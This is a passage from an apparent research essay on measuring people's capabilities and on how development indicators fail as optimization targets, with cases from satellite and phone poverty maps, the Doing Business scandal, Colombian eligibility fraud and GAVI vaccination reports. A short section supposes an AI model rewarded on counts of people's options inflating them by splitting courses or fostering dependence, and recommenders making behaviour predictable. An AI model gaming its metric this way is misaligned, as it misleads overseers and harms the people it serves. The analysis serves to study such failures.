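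Sen does not accept Pettit's condition as part of capability. Qizilbash's *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom* recounts Sen's reply, which compares three situations of a disabled woman. In the first, nobody helps her, so she cannot leave her house. In the second, volunteers always help her go out when she wants to. In the third, she has well-paid servants who must obey her. Sen holds that she can go out in the second and third situations. On Pettit's view, she is unfree in both the first and the second. Sen considers freedom from dependence important, but wants to keep it separate from capability because the first two situations are so different.

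Qizilbash suggests that the capability approach can also distinguish the second situation from the third. If the woman cannot respect herself while relying on volunteers, she lacks the capability for self-respect in the second. This works only if dependence affects her self-respect. Otherwise, the measure does not capture the volunteers' power to stop helping.

Sen's separation is safer for an optimizer than treating a dependent option as no option. The optimizer could send the volunteers away without any measured loss if their help had no value in the measure, and could replace the woman's legal right to assistance with equally reliable charity if their help had full value. To avoid both mistakes, the measure could record whether she can go out, who could stop her, and what she could do about it. An AI system that provides options at its own discretion is in the ruler's position, and a record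 of its reliability cannot show whether people could hold it to its promises.

### Country scores and personal security

Two international measures assess the security of whole countries. The United Nations' Multidimensional Vulnerability Index combines developing countries' exposure to economic, environmental and social shocks with their lack of structural resilience. Its supporters want lenders and donors to consider more than national income, which can make a small island look safe even if one hurricane could ruin its economy. The fragility framework of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compares the risks a country faces with the capacity of its state and communities to cope with them, across six dimensions: economic, environmental, human, political, security and societal.

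These scores can help a donor choose between countries, but they do not measure how secure any one person's capabilities are. A country may improve its score by depending less on a single export, without protecting a tenant from eviction or a wife from her husband's control. Ligon and Schechter found in Bulgaria that national shocks matter to households, but a household's savings, jobs and relatives affect how much damage the shocks do.

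Even a correct national average would not be enough to measure security. Suppose that everyone in one country has a 17.5% yearly risk of losing their home. In another, half the population has a 5% risk and half has a 30% risk. The average risk is the same, but if nobody who loses a home finds a new one, 15% of people in the first country will still have theirs after ten years, compared with 31% in the second. Almost all of those people in the second country will be from the safer half.

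### Trading durability for more options now

An optimizer judged on a snapshot has a reason to make options numerous and fragile. Suppose an agency can create either 100 jobs that each have a 30% chance of ending in any year, or 60 jobs that each have a 5% chance. If it does not replace the jobs that end, the expected numbers left are:

| Time | Insecure jobs | Secure jobs |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 60 |
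| After 1 year | 70 | 57 |
| After 2 years | 49 | 54 |
| After 5 years | 17 | 46 |
| After 10 years | 3 | 36 |

An agency judged after one year would choose the insecure jobs, even though the secure ones would provide about twice as many years of work over the decade. It could also create more jobs now by neglecting repairs or spending emergency funds, and neither would lower its score until something went wrong.

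Rewarding the agency for each new job, without penalizing it for lost ones, would make matters worse because the agency would gain from the insecurity it was supposed to reduce. Keeping 100 insecure jobs filled would mean replacing about 30 every year, and the agency would get credit for each replacement. Keeping 60 secure jobs filled would earn it credit for only about three replacements a year.

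Counting how long each option lasts would remove this incentive, and some AI objectives similarly give more weight to goals a person can reach reliably. But the agency must count the years in which people could have a job. If it counted the years they stay in one, it could raise its score by making workers sign contracts they cannot leave.

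## Can satellite images and phone records stand in for surveys?

Measuring how secure people's options are requires interviewing the same households repeatedly, and many governments can't afford to interview them even once. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues note in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022) that only half of the poorest countries had completed a census in the previous ten years. Satellites already photograph every village and phone companies log every call, so researchers have tried to estimate living standards from these records. The estimates are cheap and frequent and cover whole countries, which would make them a convenient target for an optimizer.

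### From a survey to a map

*Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps* describes the usual method, which has four steps:

1. Survey a sample of households and calculate a wealth score for each village or person. Researchers call these scores labels.
2. Collect satellite images of the same villages, or phone records of the same people.
3. Train a model to predict the labels from the images or records.
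4. Apply the model to villages or people that nobody has surveyed.

Models that use satellite images or phone records are often trained to predict an index of possessions. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) uses the International Wealth Index, which scores households from 0, for those that own none of the listed assets, to 100, for those that own them all. The assets include a television, a car and a flush toilet. The paper's model also estimates a range that should contain a neighbourhood's true score 90% of the time.

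Joshua Blumenstock, Gabriel Cadamuro and Robert On applied the method to phone records in Rwanda in 2015. Their predictions correlated at 0.68 with the survey results, according to *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023). In 2016, Neal Jean and colleagues used satellite images. They had little survey data to train on, so they first trained a model to predict each place's brightness at night from daytime images, then used the visual features it had learned to predict wealth. In 2022, Guanghua Chi and colleagues published wealth estimates for all low- and middle-income countries, on a grid of squares 2.4 km across.

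*A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues, 2026) presents Tempov, one of the strongest recent models. The researchers trained it on three million pairs of satellite images, each pair showing the same settlement in different seasons of one year. The training rewards the model for describing both images alike, so that it doesn't treat fields turning green after the rains as economic growth. The researchers then adjusted the model using census and survey labels.

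Tempov explained about 86% of the variation in wealth between places in Malawi and 74% in Mozambique. Changes in wealth over a decade were harder to predict. Tempov explained 69% of the variation in these changes in Malawi and 46% in Mozambique, while many competing models did little better than chance. These results relied on full censuses at both ends of the decade. When the model had only 5% of the labels from the earlier census, the figures fell to 31% and 29%.

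*KidSat* (2024) similarly found that models of child poverty were worse at forecasting poverty in later years than at predicting it in unsurveyed places. A model can distinguish rich places from poor ones using features that rarely change, such as distance from a city, but these features cannot show whether a place is getting richer.

### Choosing who gets emergency cash in Togo

Togo's government launched a cash programme called Novissi in April 2020, when lockdowns had stopped many people from working. The government had no register of household incomes, and its last census, from 2011, did not cover wealth. It first paid informal workers around the capital, whom it could identify from the occupations in the voter registry. It then wanted to reach the rural poor, with help from the charity GiveDirectly.

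Aiken and colleagues designed a two-stage rule. They used Chi and colleagues' satellite estimates to find the poorest 100 of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas. To find the poorest people within them, they matched a phone survey of 8,915 subscribers to their phone records, and trained a model to estimate every subscriber's daily consumption. The records included when people called, how many contacts they had and where they travelled, but not what they said. People qualified if the model put their consumption below $1.25 a day, as it did for the poorest 29% of subscribers.

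The table shows the share of the poorest 29% that each method would have missed in the rural programme and in a hypothetical national one.

| Method | Missed in the 100 poorest cantons | Missed nationwide |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
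| Informal workers | 78% | 76% |
| The poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Proxy means test, using a household survey | – | 37% |

Phone records were the best method available for the rural programme, though they still missed more than half of the people the programme was meant for. In a national programme, paying farm workers would have worked slightly better than using phone records. A proxy means test, which estimates consumption from a few facts about a household, would have missed far fewer people, but the government had no register with those facts for everyone. The comparison probably overstates the test's accuracy, which declines as its formula ages.

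The rural figures also depend on an imperfect standard. The phone survey did not measure consumption, so the researchers defined the "true" poor using a proxy means test that explains only about 48% of the variation in consumption. If the test wrongly classed someone as poor and the phone model did the same, the result counts as a success.

Many people did not or could not sign up, so the algorithm never assessed them. About 65% of adults owned a phone, but in rural areas 33% of women did, compared with 71% of men. Applicants also needed a voter card, which about 87% of adults had, and a record of recent phone use. About 40% of registered voters in the eligible areas tried to sign up, and 72% of those who tried succeeded. If these losses were independent of poverty and of each other, about one in seven of the poorest registered voters would have signed up and been accepted by the model (0.40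 × 0.72 × 0.47 = 14%). The losses overlap, so this is a rough estimate.

Among phone users, the model was no more likely to wrongly exclude women than men. This is reassuring about the algorithm, but the programme could still miss women without phones, because the model gives them no score. If an optimizer maximized subscribers' average predicted consumption, helping these women would not improve its result.

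Precision also fell by 10–14% when the phone records or the model were about 18 months old, which nearly cancelled the advantage over choosing whole areas. If the government used the method repeatedly, people might change how they used their phones to qualify.

### Detecting whether the cash helped

Choosing recipients only requires ranking people at one point in time, but an optimizer must detect changes to learn whether a payment has worked or which actions raise living standards. Novissi allowed a direct test of this because the organizers randomly chose whom to pay first. Of the 49,083 eligible people who had registered, 27,673 received five monthly payments of about $15.50 for women and $13 for men. The other 21,410 received the money later and did not know it was coming.

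To compare the groups, Aiken and colleagues surveyed 9,511 people by phone before the second group had received anything, and separately predicted everyone's welfare from phone records. They trained one set of models on a survey from before the payments and another on the survey from after them. The table gives the estimated effects in standard deviations. A dash means the earlier survey lacked the necessary questions.

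| Outcome | Effect in the survey | Phone model trained before payments | Phone model trained after payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food security | 0.064 | −0.003 | 0.005 |
| Mental health | 0.072 | – | 0.028 |
| Perceived economic status | 0.040 | −0.013 | 0.001 |
| All seven welfare indices combined | 0.061 | – | 0.015 |

The survey showed small improvements, and the phone models missed most of them. Only the models' estimate for mental health came close to statistical significance. An optimizer relying on the model trained before the payments would have concluded that the money made recipients slightly poorer, because that model estimated that their consumption fell by 0.7 cents a day. The drop was statistically significant, but the survey did not confirm it.

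Noise in the survey doesn't seem to explain the failure. The researchers knew who had been paid, so they tested whether phone records could reveal it. Given one person who had been paid and one who had not, the model identified the paid one about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys* reports that recipients used their phones only slightly more. The number of calls, for example, rose by 0.021 standard deviations.

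Accuracy rose to 99.8% when the researchers added mobile money records, because the payments had arrived by mobile money, which is why they had left these records out of the main analysis. Mobile money use also helps predict wealth, so a model that included it might score people as richer just because they had been paid by phone, whether or not they ate any better.

Aiken and colleagues suggest several other explanations. Everyone in the trial was poor, which left little variation to predict. Phone use may reflect long-term wealth, such as whether someone can afford a smartphone, more than a few months of better meals. Long-term poverty also varies much more from canton to canton than food security does, and the models relied heavily on where people lived. A payment does not change where a person lives, so a model that predicts mainly from location will miss its effect.

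Larger and more visible changes are easier to detect. Aiken and colleagues cite a study in rural Kenya that used satellite images of housing to estimate the effects of one-time payments of $1,000. Its results were similar to those from surveys, though noisier. Another study, of new electricity lines in Uganda, also produced results in the same range as surveys. An optimizer guided by satellite images would therefore have more reason to fund new roofs than food or mental health care, even where people needed food or care more.

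The published version, *Estimating impact with surveys versus digital traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2025), also found that combining the predictions with survey answers collected after the payments gave estimated effects similar to those from the survey. Phone records could thus supplement a follow-up survey but not replace it.

### Why predictions shrink toward the mean

Even a model that responds to real changes will usually underestimate them. Suppose four villages look identical from above but have wealth scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40. A model trained to minimize squared error will predict the average, 25, for all four, which is 15 points too high for the poorest village and 15 too low for the richest. If a project raises the poorest village from 10 to 20 without changing anything visible, its predicted score stays at 25.

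Most images contain some information about wealth, so real predictions shrink only part of the way to the mean. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, describe the pattern with a straight line:

predicted wealth = *k* × true wealth + *m* + error

A model's average prediction for a village is *k* times the village's true wealth score plus *m*, where *k* is a number between 0 and 1 and *m* is a constant. Models trained on surveys from 30 African countries explained about 75% of the variation in wealth and had an average *k* of 0.79. If *m* is 6.3, a village with a true score of 30 gets the right prediction on average, while one at 10 is predicted to have 14.2 and one at 60 to have 53.7. An agency that helps villages with predicted scores below 12 would probably miss the village at 10.

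Estimated effects shrink by the same factor. If a project raises villages from 20 to 30, their average prediction rises from 22.1 to 30, so a 10-point gain looks like 7.9 points. An optimizer would undervalue the project and might choose a worse one whose effects a survey had measured in full.

Pettersson and colleagues compare several corrections. The simplest estimates *k* and *m* from surveyed villages that played no part in training, then reverses the formula:

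corrected wealth = (predicted wealth − *m*)/*k*

This raises the estimated gain from 7.9 back to 10. It also multiplies the random errors by 1/0.79, making them about 27% larger, so it is more useful for averages than for single villages. It doesn't change the villages' ranking, so it can't help an agency that simply funds the poorest hundred. A second method, Tweedie's correction, adjusts each prediction according to how common similar predictions are. In simulations where uncorrected estimates captured only about 54% of the true effects, both corrections brought the estimates within 1% of the true effects.

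Another approach trains the models with a penalty for errors concentrated in one part of the wealth range. This raised *k* to 0.99, but the models then explained only 67–70% of the variation. Prediction-powered inference instead uses a small new survey. If a model's average prediction for a region is 30, and the new survey shows that its predictions are 3 points too high on average, the corrected estimate is 27. With enough new survey data, this method did better than Tweedie's correction.

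Pettersson and colleagues also compared areas that had received World Bank or Chinese aid projects with areas that had not. With Tweedie's correction, the differences in predicted wealth closely matched those in surveyed wealth. However, some of these differences may have existed before the projects, so the match doesn't establish that the predictions would detect a change the projects caused. The corrections that use no new data assume that a gain in wealth affects the images in the same way as existing differences in wealth do, so they can't recover a gain that leaves no visible trace.

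### Cities, countryside and national accuracy

A model can predict wealth accurately across a whole country but fail to tell richer places from poorer ones within its regions. Suppose that half of a country's neighbourhoods are urban, with an average wealth score of 60, and half are rural, with an average of 20. Within each half, scores have a standard deviation of 10. A model that only distinguishes urban from rural would predict 60 or 20 for every neighbourhood. The variance between the halves is 20² = 400 and the variance within them is 10² = 100, so the model explains 400/500, or 80%, of the national variation, but none of the variation within either half. An agency using it to find the poorest places would overlook every poor urban neighbourhood and choose at random among the rural ones.

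Real models have a milder form of this problem. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock, 2023) found that in all ten countries it examined, the predictions ranked places substantially better across the whole country than within urban or rural areas alone. It warns that differences in errors between urban and rural areas can undermine policies based on the maps. Phone models also lose accuracy, as in Togo, where the correlation between predicted and measured poverty was 0.46 nationally but 0.31 in rural areas.

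A national accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide for an optimizer that works within one region. The relevant figure is the model's accuracy among the people the optimizer will choose between.

### When the surveys stop

Many satellite models get their labels from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which have covered households in more than 90 countries. The United States Agency for International Development (USAID) funded the surveys. The second Trump administration dissolved USAID and moved its remaining work to the State Department. In September 2025, Pettersson and colleagues wrote that the cuts made new DHS data unlikely.

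Some US funding for surveys may return. *The Advancing Global Health Annual Program Statement (AGH/APS) Mechanism*, an analysis by the US health policy organization KFF, reports that the State Department has invited applications for several kinds of health work, including population-based surveys and surveillance. At the time of the analysis, the department had not publicly announced any awards, so it is unclear which surveys, if any, the money will support.

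Newer models can make better use of the survey data that remain. In Malawi, Zheng and colleagues started with the 2008 census and added 10% of a 2016 survey, only 144 examples. Their estimates of wealth in 2018 were about as accurate as those from competing models that used the whole survey. They have also mapped wealth across Africa for 2015 and 2025, using surveys from 34 countries. In countries left out of the training data, their model ranked places by wealth fairly well but estimated their actual wealth less reliably. A government could use such a map to decide which of its districts to help first, but not to judge how many fall below a fixed standard.

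Old survey data are a weak substitute for new data. In Mozambique, using each place's wealth in 2007 as an estimate for 2017 was less accurate than giving every place the same average score. In the Togo trial, a model trained only nine months earlier explained 3.0% of the variation in poverty after the payments, compared with 4.9% for one trained on the new survey. Without new surveys, nobody can tell how much accuracy a model has lost. The risk is greater if an optimizer acts on the predictions, because its actions may change how wealth relates to roofs, roads or phone calls.

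### Wealth is still not capability

Nearly all these models predict possessions or consumption. Zheng and colleagues use an asset index that includes bicycles, so Boris's household would score higher for owning a bicycle he can't ride, even if the model predicted the index perfectly.

*KidSat* comes closer to measuring functionings because it predicts several kinds of child deprivation, but it describes satellite imagery as "at best a proxy" for them. Phone records can add information about where people go, but they cover only the journeys people made, so a woman who stays at home by choice may look the same as one whose family forbids her to leave.

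Researchers could train a model on answers to a capability questionnaire instead of wealth scores. The Togo results give little reason to expect this to work with phone records, which explained less than 1% of the variation in food security, mental health or perceived economic status in the survey after the payments. Even a model that predicted the answers accurately would reproduce any bias in them. If women in the surveyed villages had lowered their expectations and learned to report that they could do everything they wanted, the model would predict similar answers for similar villages.

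## What happens when development indicators become targets?

A poverty map can be wrong even if nobody tries to influence it, but once money or prestige depends on an indicator, people also have a reason to change its value. Suppose a donor pays a clinic for every child it vaccinates. The clinic can vaccinate more children, which is a real improvement. It can also record vaccinations for children it never saw. Or it can inject vaccine that has spoiled in the heat, so that the count of injections is accurate but the children aren't protected.

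Goodhart's law covers both the invented children and the spoiled vaccine, but they need different remedies. An auditor could discover the false records by visiting the children's homes, though she would have to test children's blood to discover the spoiled vaccine.

### A ranking altered from within

The World Bank launched its Doing Business project in 2002 to compare regulations on small and medium-sized companies across countries. The first report covered 133 economies and the last, in 2019, covered 190, according to the World Bank's *More about us*. Doing Business did not measure capabilities, although starting a business is an opportunity many people value. It is relevant here because investigators documented how its data changed.

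In June 2020, people inside the World Bank reported irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions of *Doing Business*. The bank paused the next edition, ordered several reviews, and in January 2021 hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), the firm's report, covers improper changes to the data for China in the 2018 edition and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition.

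China was heading for 85th place in the World Bank's ranking. Niepelt's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* quotes press coverage of attempts to raise its position in the days before publication, for example by including data for Hong Kong. The investigators concluded that when these attempts failed, the bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, "became directly involved", and staff altered the indicators for starting a business, legal rights in getting credit, and paying taxes. The Press Herald reports that the investigators also found pressure on staff from the office of the bank's president, Jim Yong Kim. Georgieva disagreed fundamentally with the findings about her role. The bank released the investigators' report in September 2021 and discontinued the ranking.

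Changing the three indicators did not make it any easier for a Chinese company to register or borrow. Adding Hong Kong would not have made it easier either, but China would have risen even if every number had been accurate, because "China" would have included a richer city with different laws.

In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, the economist Paul Romer, who was responsible for the 2017 report, recalls that he had already expressed deep concern about how easily people could manipulate the rankings. Auditing the countries would not have prevented the changes to the data, because they were made inside the organization that compiled the index. An AI system that both acts on an indicator and maintains its data would be in the same position as that organization.

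The bank's replacement, Business Ready or B-READY, began in 2024 with 50 economies. It scores them in three separate categories to avoid the old ranking's problems, and Hungary, Estonia and Singapore took the top spots, according to Lawder's Reuters report, *World Bank launches new business climate survey*. With separate categories, a government has no single position to lobby over, though it may still care about each score. B-READY also combines expert questionnaires with company surveys, which can show whether a reform on paper has reached the people it was meant to help.

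The World Bank's *Business Ready 2025* (2025) is an interim edition covering 101 economies, with a full edition planned for 2026. The bank has published a manual of protocols and safeguards for producing the data, and the project's staff work with the bank's ethics and compliance experts. The project is too new to tell whether these safeguards would withstand pressure from the bank's own managers.

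### When rankings lead to reform

Doing Business also prompted real changes. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) presented evidence that governments had changed their business regulations in response to the ranking, and that some had reorganized parts of their bureaucracies. *Politics by Number* (Kelley and Simmons, 2015) found a similar effect from the annual report in which the US government grades other countries' efforts against human trafficking. Countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them, and also if they were on its watch list.

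This is good evidence that publicity alone, without payment, can move governments, but weaker evidence that people's lives improved. A law against trafficking is a real reform, and outsiders can check that it exists, but it helps victims only if the police enforce it. A government could likewise shorten the official procedure for registering a company while its clerks keep demanding bribes. Rankings based on written rules reward governments for changing the rules, so researchers need separate evidence, such as interviews with companies or victims, to find out what changed in practice.

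The same ranking led some governments to reform and some officials at the bank to alter data. An optimizer therefore can't assume that a target that worked in one country will work in another, or that a scandal in one country means the target achieved nothing elsewhere.

### Colombia's cutoff of 47

In the 1990s, Colombia used a poverty score to decide who could receive subsidized health insurance. Municipal officials interviewed households about their utilities, housing, education and family circumstances, and a formula turned the answers to about 24 questions into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100 (least poor). Urban families with 47 points or fewer qualified. In the working paper *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined the scores of about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003.

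Some time after July 1997, the central government gave municipal officials the formula. From 1998, many more families scored just below the cutoff of 47 than just above it, and the gap grew over time. National household surveys, whose respondents had nothing to gain from a low score, showed no such gap. Camacho and Conover also worked through about 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found that the formula itself does not produce a jump at 47.

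They then recalculated people's scores from their recorded answers. Most matched the recorded scores, so whoever cheated had usually changed the answers and let the computer calculate the total. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, and all scored 31. Across the country, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below the cutoff, compared with about half of respondents in a 1993 national survey.

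Such large batches suggest cheating by officials rather than by families lying separately. The gap at the cutoff was also larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in interviews from the six months before the next election. It was slightly smaller where more community organizations or newspaper readers could keep watch. These correlations across municipalities don't prove that elections caused the cheating, but they are consistent with mayors buying votes with insurance.

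Mayors had found another way to gain votes before they knew the formula. Many residents believed that an interview was enough to qualify them, so officials could win support by conducting more interviews, without falsifying anything. The number of interviews rose sharply before the 1997 elections.

Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of around 7% of the health and social security budget. They acknowledge that some of these people may have needed the insurance, in which case the cheating corrected a bad cutoff. But if the formula identified the poor correctly, the money should have gone to people with a better claim.

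Households can cheat too. Camacho and Conover mention stories of Colombian families hiding their possessions or borrowing and lending children. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found that households themselves caused a cluster of scores at a benefit cutoff in Georgia. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes a study in Indonesia that added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census. In a later survey, people underreported owning one by 16%, apparently to look poorer.

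To qualify for aid, a family might hide its television and falsely report not owning one, or sell it and report truthfully but end up poorer. If the agency checked homes more carefully, fewer families might lie, but more might sell their televisions.

Colombia introduced a new questionnaire in 2003 and kept the new scoring formula secret. Secrecy makes it harder to aim for a cutoff, but it also prevents families from finding mistakes in their own scores. Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study by Bottia and colleagues that documented individuals still manipulating this second version.

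### Paying for reported results

Cheating made people look poorer in Colombia, but it makes conditions look better where governments or schools receive money for progress. GAVI, an international alliance that funds vaccination in poor countries, paid governments $20 for each additional child they reported as immunized. *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim et al., 2008) compared official figures with household surveys for 193 countries between 1986 and 2006, counting children who had received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough.

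Immunization coverage had risen, but more slowly than governments reported. In the countries receiving GAVI's reward payments, surveys implied that 7.4 million children had been immunized, while official reports put the number at nearly 14 million, according to HealthDay's *Independent Audit of Global Child Immunizations Urged*. At $20 per additional child, the difference would be worth about $130 million if all the children in it counted as additional. GAVI froze the payments after the study appeared, according to Development Today's *GAVI halts reward payments* (2008).

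Gavi replied that no single method is a gold standard, and that surveys may undercount doses because they depend on mothers remembering each one. It had chosen official data because they were timely and it wanted to strengthen governments' own record-keeping. It also cited a 2007 independent evaluation that found the programme had helped raise immunization rates.

The payments may well have produced both real vaccinations and false reports. Survey respondents' forgetfulness could explain a steady gap between surveys and official figures, but not one that widened when payments began. *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2015) treats the vaccination programme as a case of governments misreporting to foreign donors.

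Official figures can mislead the governments that collect them. When African governments replaced school fees with a grant for each pupil, schools gained money for every name on the register. Based on 46 surveys in 21 countries, the Center for Global Development reports that official figures tended to exaggerate enrolment growth. In Kenya, official enrolment rose, but two sets of surveys showed no increase, even when the government abolished fees. A minister who wanted more children in school could have concluded from the official figures that the policy was working.

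A larger reward can increase both honest work and cheating. Suppose vaccinating a child costs a district $12 in town and $30 in a remote village. Inventing a child costs nothing, but the donor checks one record in 50 and fines the district $1,500 for each false one it finds, an average of $30 per invented child. The table shows what the district gains or loses on each child.

| What the district does | With a payment of $20 | With a payment of $35 |
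|---|---|---|
| Vaccinates a child in town | +$8 | +$23 |
| Vaccinates a child in a remote village | −$10 | +$5 |
| Invents a child | −$10 | +$5 |

At $20, the district reports honestly but neglects the villages. At $35, sending nurses there is worthwhile, but reporting invented children pays just as much and takes no work. If the donor also checked one record in 40, each invented child would cost the district $37.50 on average, more than the $35 it brought in. An optimizer that raised payments to reach poorer children would therefore also need to strengthen its checks. These checks would still miss spoiled vaccine unless they included blood tests.

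### Checking growth against night lights

Some figures cannot be checked against a household survey. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares countries' reported economic growth with changes in the light that satellites detect at night. Lights usually get brighter as an economy grows, and a government cannot change a foreign satellite's record by editing its own accounts.

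Suppose lights at night become 10% brighter in both a democracy and a dictatorship. If the democracy reports 3% growth and the dictatorship reports 4%, the dictatorship may be exaggerating. Or its economy may add less light for the same amount of growth, for example because it relies on different industries. Martinez accounted for many such differences between countries and still found that the same increase in light came with higher reported growth in more authoritarian countries. He concludes that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%.

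The timing supports his interpretation. In an earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2018), the gap was larger in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country became ineligible for foreign aid. Differences in industry would not easily explain all three patterns. A government has more reason to exaggerate in a bad year and less reason to appear poor once it can't receive aid.

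Small exaggerations in annual growth accumulate. If a country grows by 3% a year but reports 4.05%, its reported income will be about 22% too high after 20 years. If the country's Human Development Index and its income component are both about 0.7, this error would raise the index by 0.01, ten times the global improvement in 2025.

Night lights can reveal a pattern across many countries, but they are too rough a measure to prove that one country's figure for one year is false. They also work as a check because governments gain little from brightness itself. That would change if an optimizer rewarded brighter lights, because officials would then have a reason to leave the streetlights on all night.

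### Scores that allow for gaming

Audits and independent data can expose false figures after the fact. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight instead try to predict how people will respond to a score, and choose its weights accordingly. Their method applies to scores based on behaviour, such as those that lenders in Kenya derive from phone records to decide who gets a loan.

Take a score with one behaviour, such as the number of calls a person makes. Let *n* be the number she would make if nobody rewarded her, *β* the payment the score gives for each call, and *c* a number that determines how quickly extra calls become a burden. Changing her calls from *n* to *x* costs her ½*c*(*x* − *n*)². She will keep adding calls until the next one costs as much as it earns, which happens when *c*(*x* − *n*) = *β*. Therefore

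*x* = *n* + *β*/*c*
score = *α* + *β*(*n* + *β*/*c*)

In this model, people's behaviour is their natural behaviour plus a change that grows with the reward and with how easy the behaviour is to alter. A standard method chooses the constant *α* and the weight *β* to fit people's natural behaviour. The robust method chooses them to fit the behaviour expected after people learn the rule. With several behaviours, it shifts weight away from those that are easy to change.

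A score becomes misleading when some people can game it more easily than others, because it then partly measures their skill at gaming it. If everyone changed their behaviour by the same amount, *α* could absorb the change and the score would remain accurate.

Björkegren and colleagues tested the method on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. An app recorded how they used their phones, but not what they said or wrote. In some weeks it paid them for changing one randomly chosen behaviour, such as sending more texts, so the researchers could estimate each *c*. Texts were easier to change than calls, and outgoing communication was easier than incoming. The person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy to change their behaviour as the person at the 10th.

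The app then offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, about $10, if it guessed that a participant had a high income. Higher earners tended to make more calls and send fewer texts. The standard rule deducted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text, which would lead an average person to send about 11 fewer a week, given the estimated difficulty of changing this behavior. The robust rule deducted only 0.107 cents, which would reduce texts by about three a week. It kept most of the weight on outgoing calls, which were harder to fake.

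Other participants could earn money for resembling an intelligent person or an active phone user. The researchers randomly chose which rule applied and whether participants could see it. The table gives the typical error in the weekly payment, averaged across the three kinds of target.

| Situation | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | $3.70 | $3.75 |
| Reward, with the rule kept secret | $4.00 | $3.80 |
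| Reward, with the rule disclosed | $4.93 | $4.31 |

The robust rule was five cents less accurate than the standard rule when nobody had a reason to game the score, but 62 cents more accurate when everyone could see the rule. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a later version of the paper, estimates that disclosure makes the standard rule perform 23% worse, but the robust rule only 9.3% worse. An agency could therefore explain its decisions to the public with a fairly modest loss of accuracy.

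Making a rule robust to gaming can reduce its accuracy much more when the best predictor is also the easiest to fake. The 2020 paper includes a simulation designed to show this. Without gaming, the robust rule's squared error was 9.2, compared with 0.27 for the standard rule. Gaming raised the standard rule's error to 3,961 and lowered the robust rule's to 1.9. Lenders often respond to gaming by retraining their models on people's new behaviour. In the simulation, retraining reduced the standard rule's error to 626 after one round and 4.4 after three, but it took about a thousand rounds to come close to the robust rule.

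A score that is hard to game can still be uninformative. The robust rule in the experiment was an improvement, but it still measured income poorly. Together, 12 phone behaviours explained only about 2% of the variation in income, and the typical errors were larger than the average payment.

The method also assumes that changing a behaviour doesn't change the quantity it is used to estimate. This is reasonable for texts, because sending fewer of them doesn't make anyone richer. It fails for vaccination, where the indicator may be easy to improve because vaccinating more people is easy. A rule that gave less weight to every easily changed indicator could discourage a government from doing the most useful thing it could afford. An optimizer would need separate estimates of how easy it is to make a real improvement and how easy it is to fake one.

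The method would not have helped much in Colombia either. An official typing answers into a computer can change a family's recorded schooling as easily as its recorded water supply, so no indicator is more trustworthy than the rest and deserves more weight. A better safeguard would be to have staff who do not answer to the mayor repeat a random sample of the interviews.

### When the system shapes the behaviour it counts

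In the examples so far, people changed an indicator because they knew that something depended on it. Engagement metrics, such as clicks or time spent on a website, can go wrong even if users have never heard of them, because the system being scored also decides what users see. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) observes that recommender systems, which select posts or videos, could have an incentive to make people's behaviour more predictable, because this can help increase engagement. An AI assistant rewarded according to a count of people's options could inflate that count in a similar way. If the count covered options offered, the assistant could divide one training course into ten short ones. If it covered options used, the assistant could steer people towards many small activities and away from a degree that would take years, or encourage them to ask for help with things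 they could do alone. An audit would find nothing wrong, because every record would be accurate. A better test would withhold the assistant's suggestions from a randomly chosen group for several months, then compare what people in both groups could do without its help.

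## What happens to capabilities that are not on the list?

People can lose capabilities that nobody measures, even when every record is accurate and every measured gain is real. Suppose a school's funding depends on its reading and arithmetic scores, so its teachers drop music and use the time to teach fractions well. The children learn fractions and their scores are accurate, but they lose the chance to learn an instrument because whoever chose the tests left music out.

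### Who should write the list?

Nussbaum's ten central capabilities are life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (Nussbaum, 2003), she argues that Sen's general appeal to freedom is too vague to guide a theory of justice. Some freedoms limit others, some are trivial and some are bad, so a theory has to commit to particular ones. Her list is tentative, and each society can specify the items in its own way.

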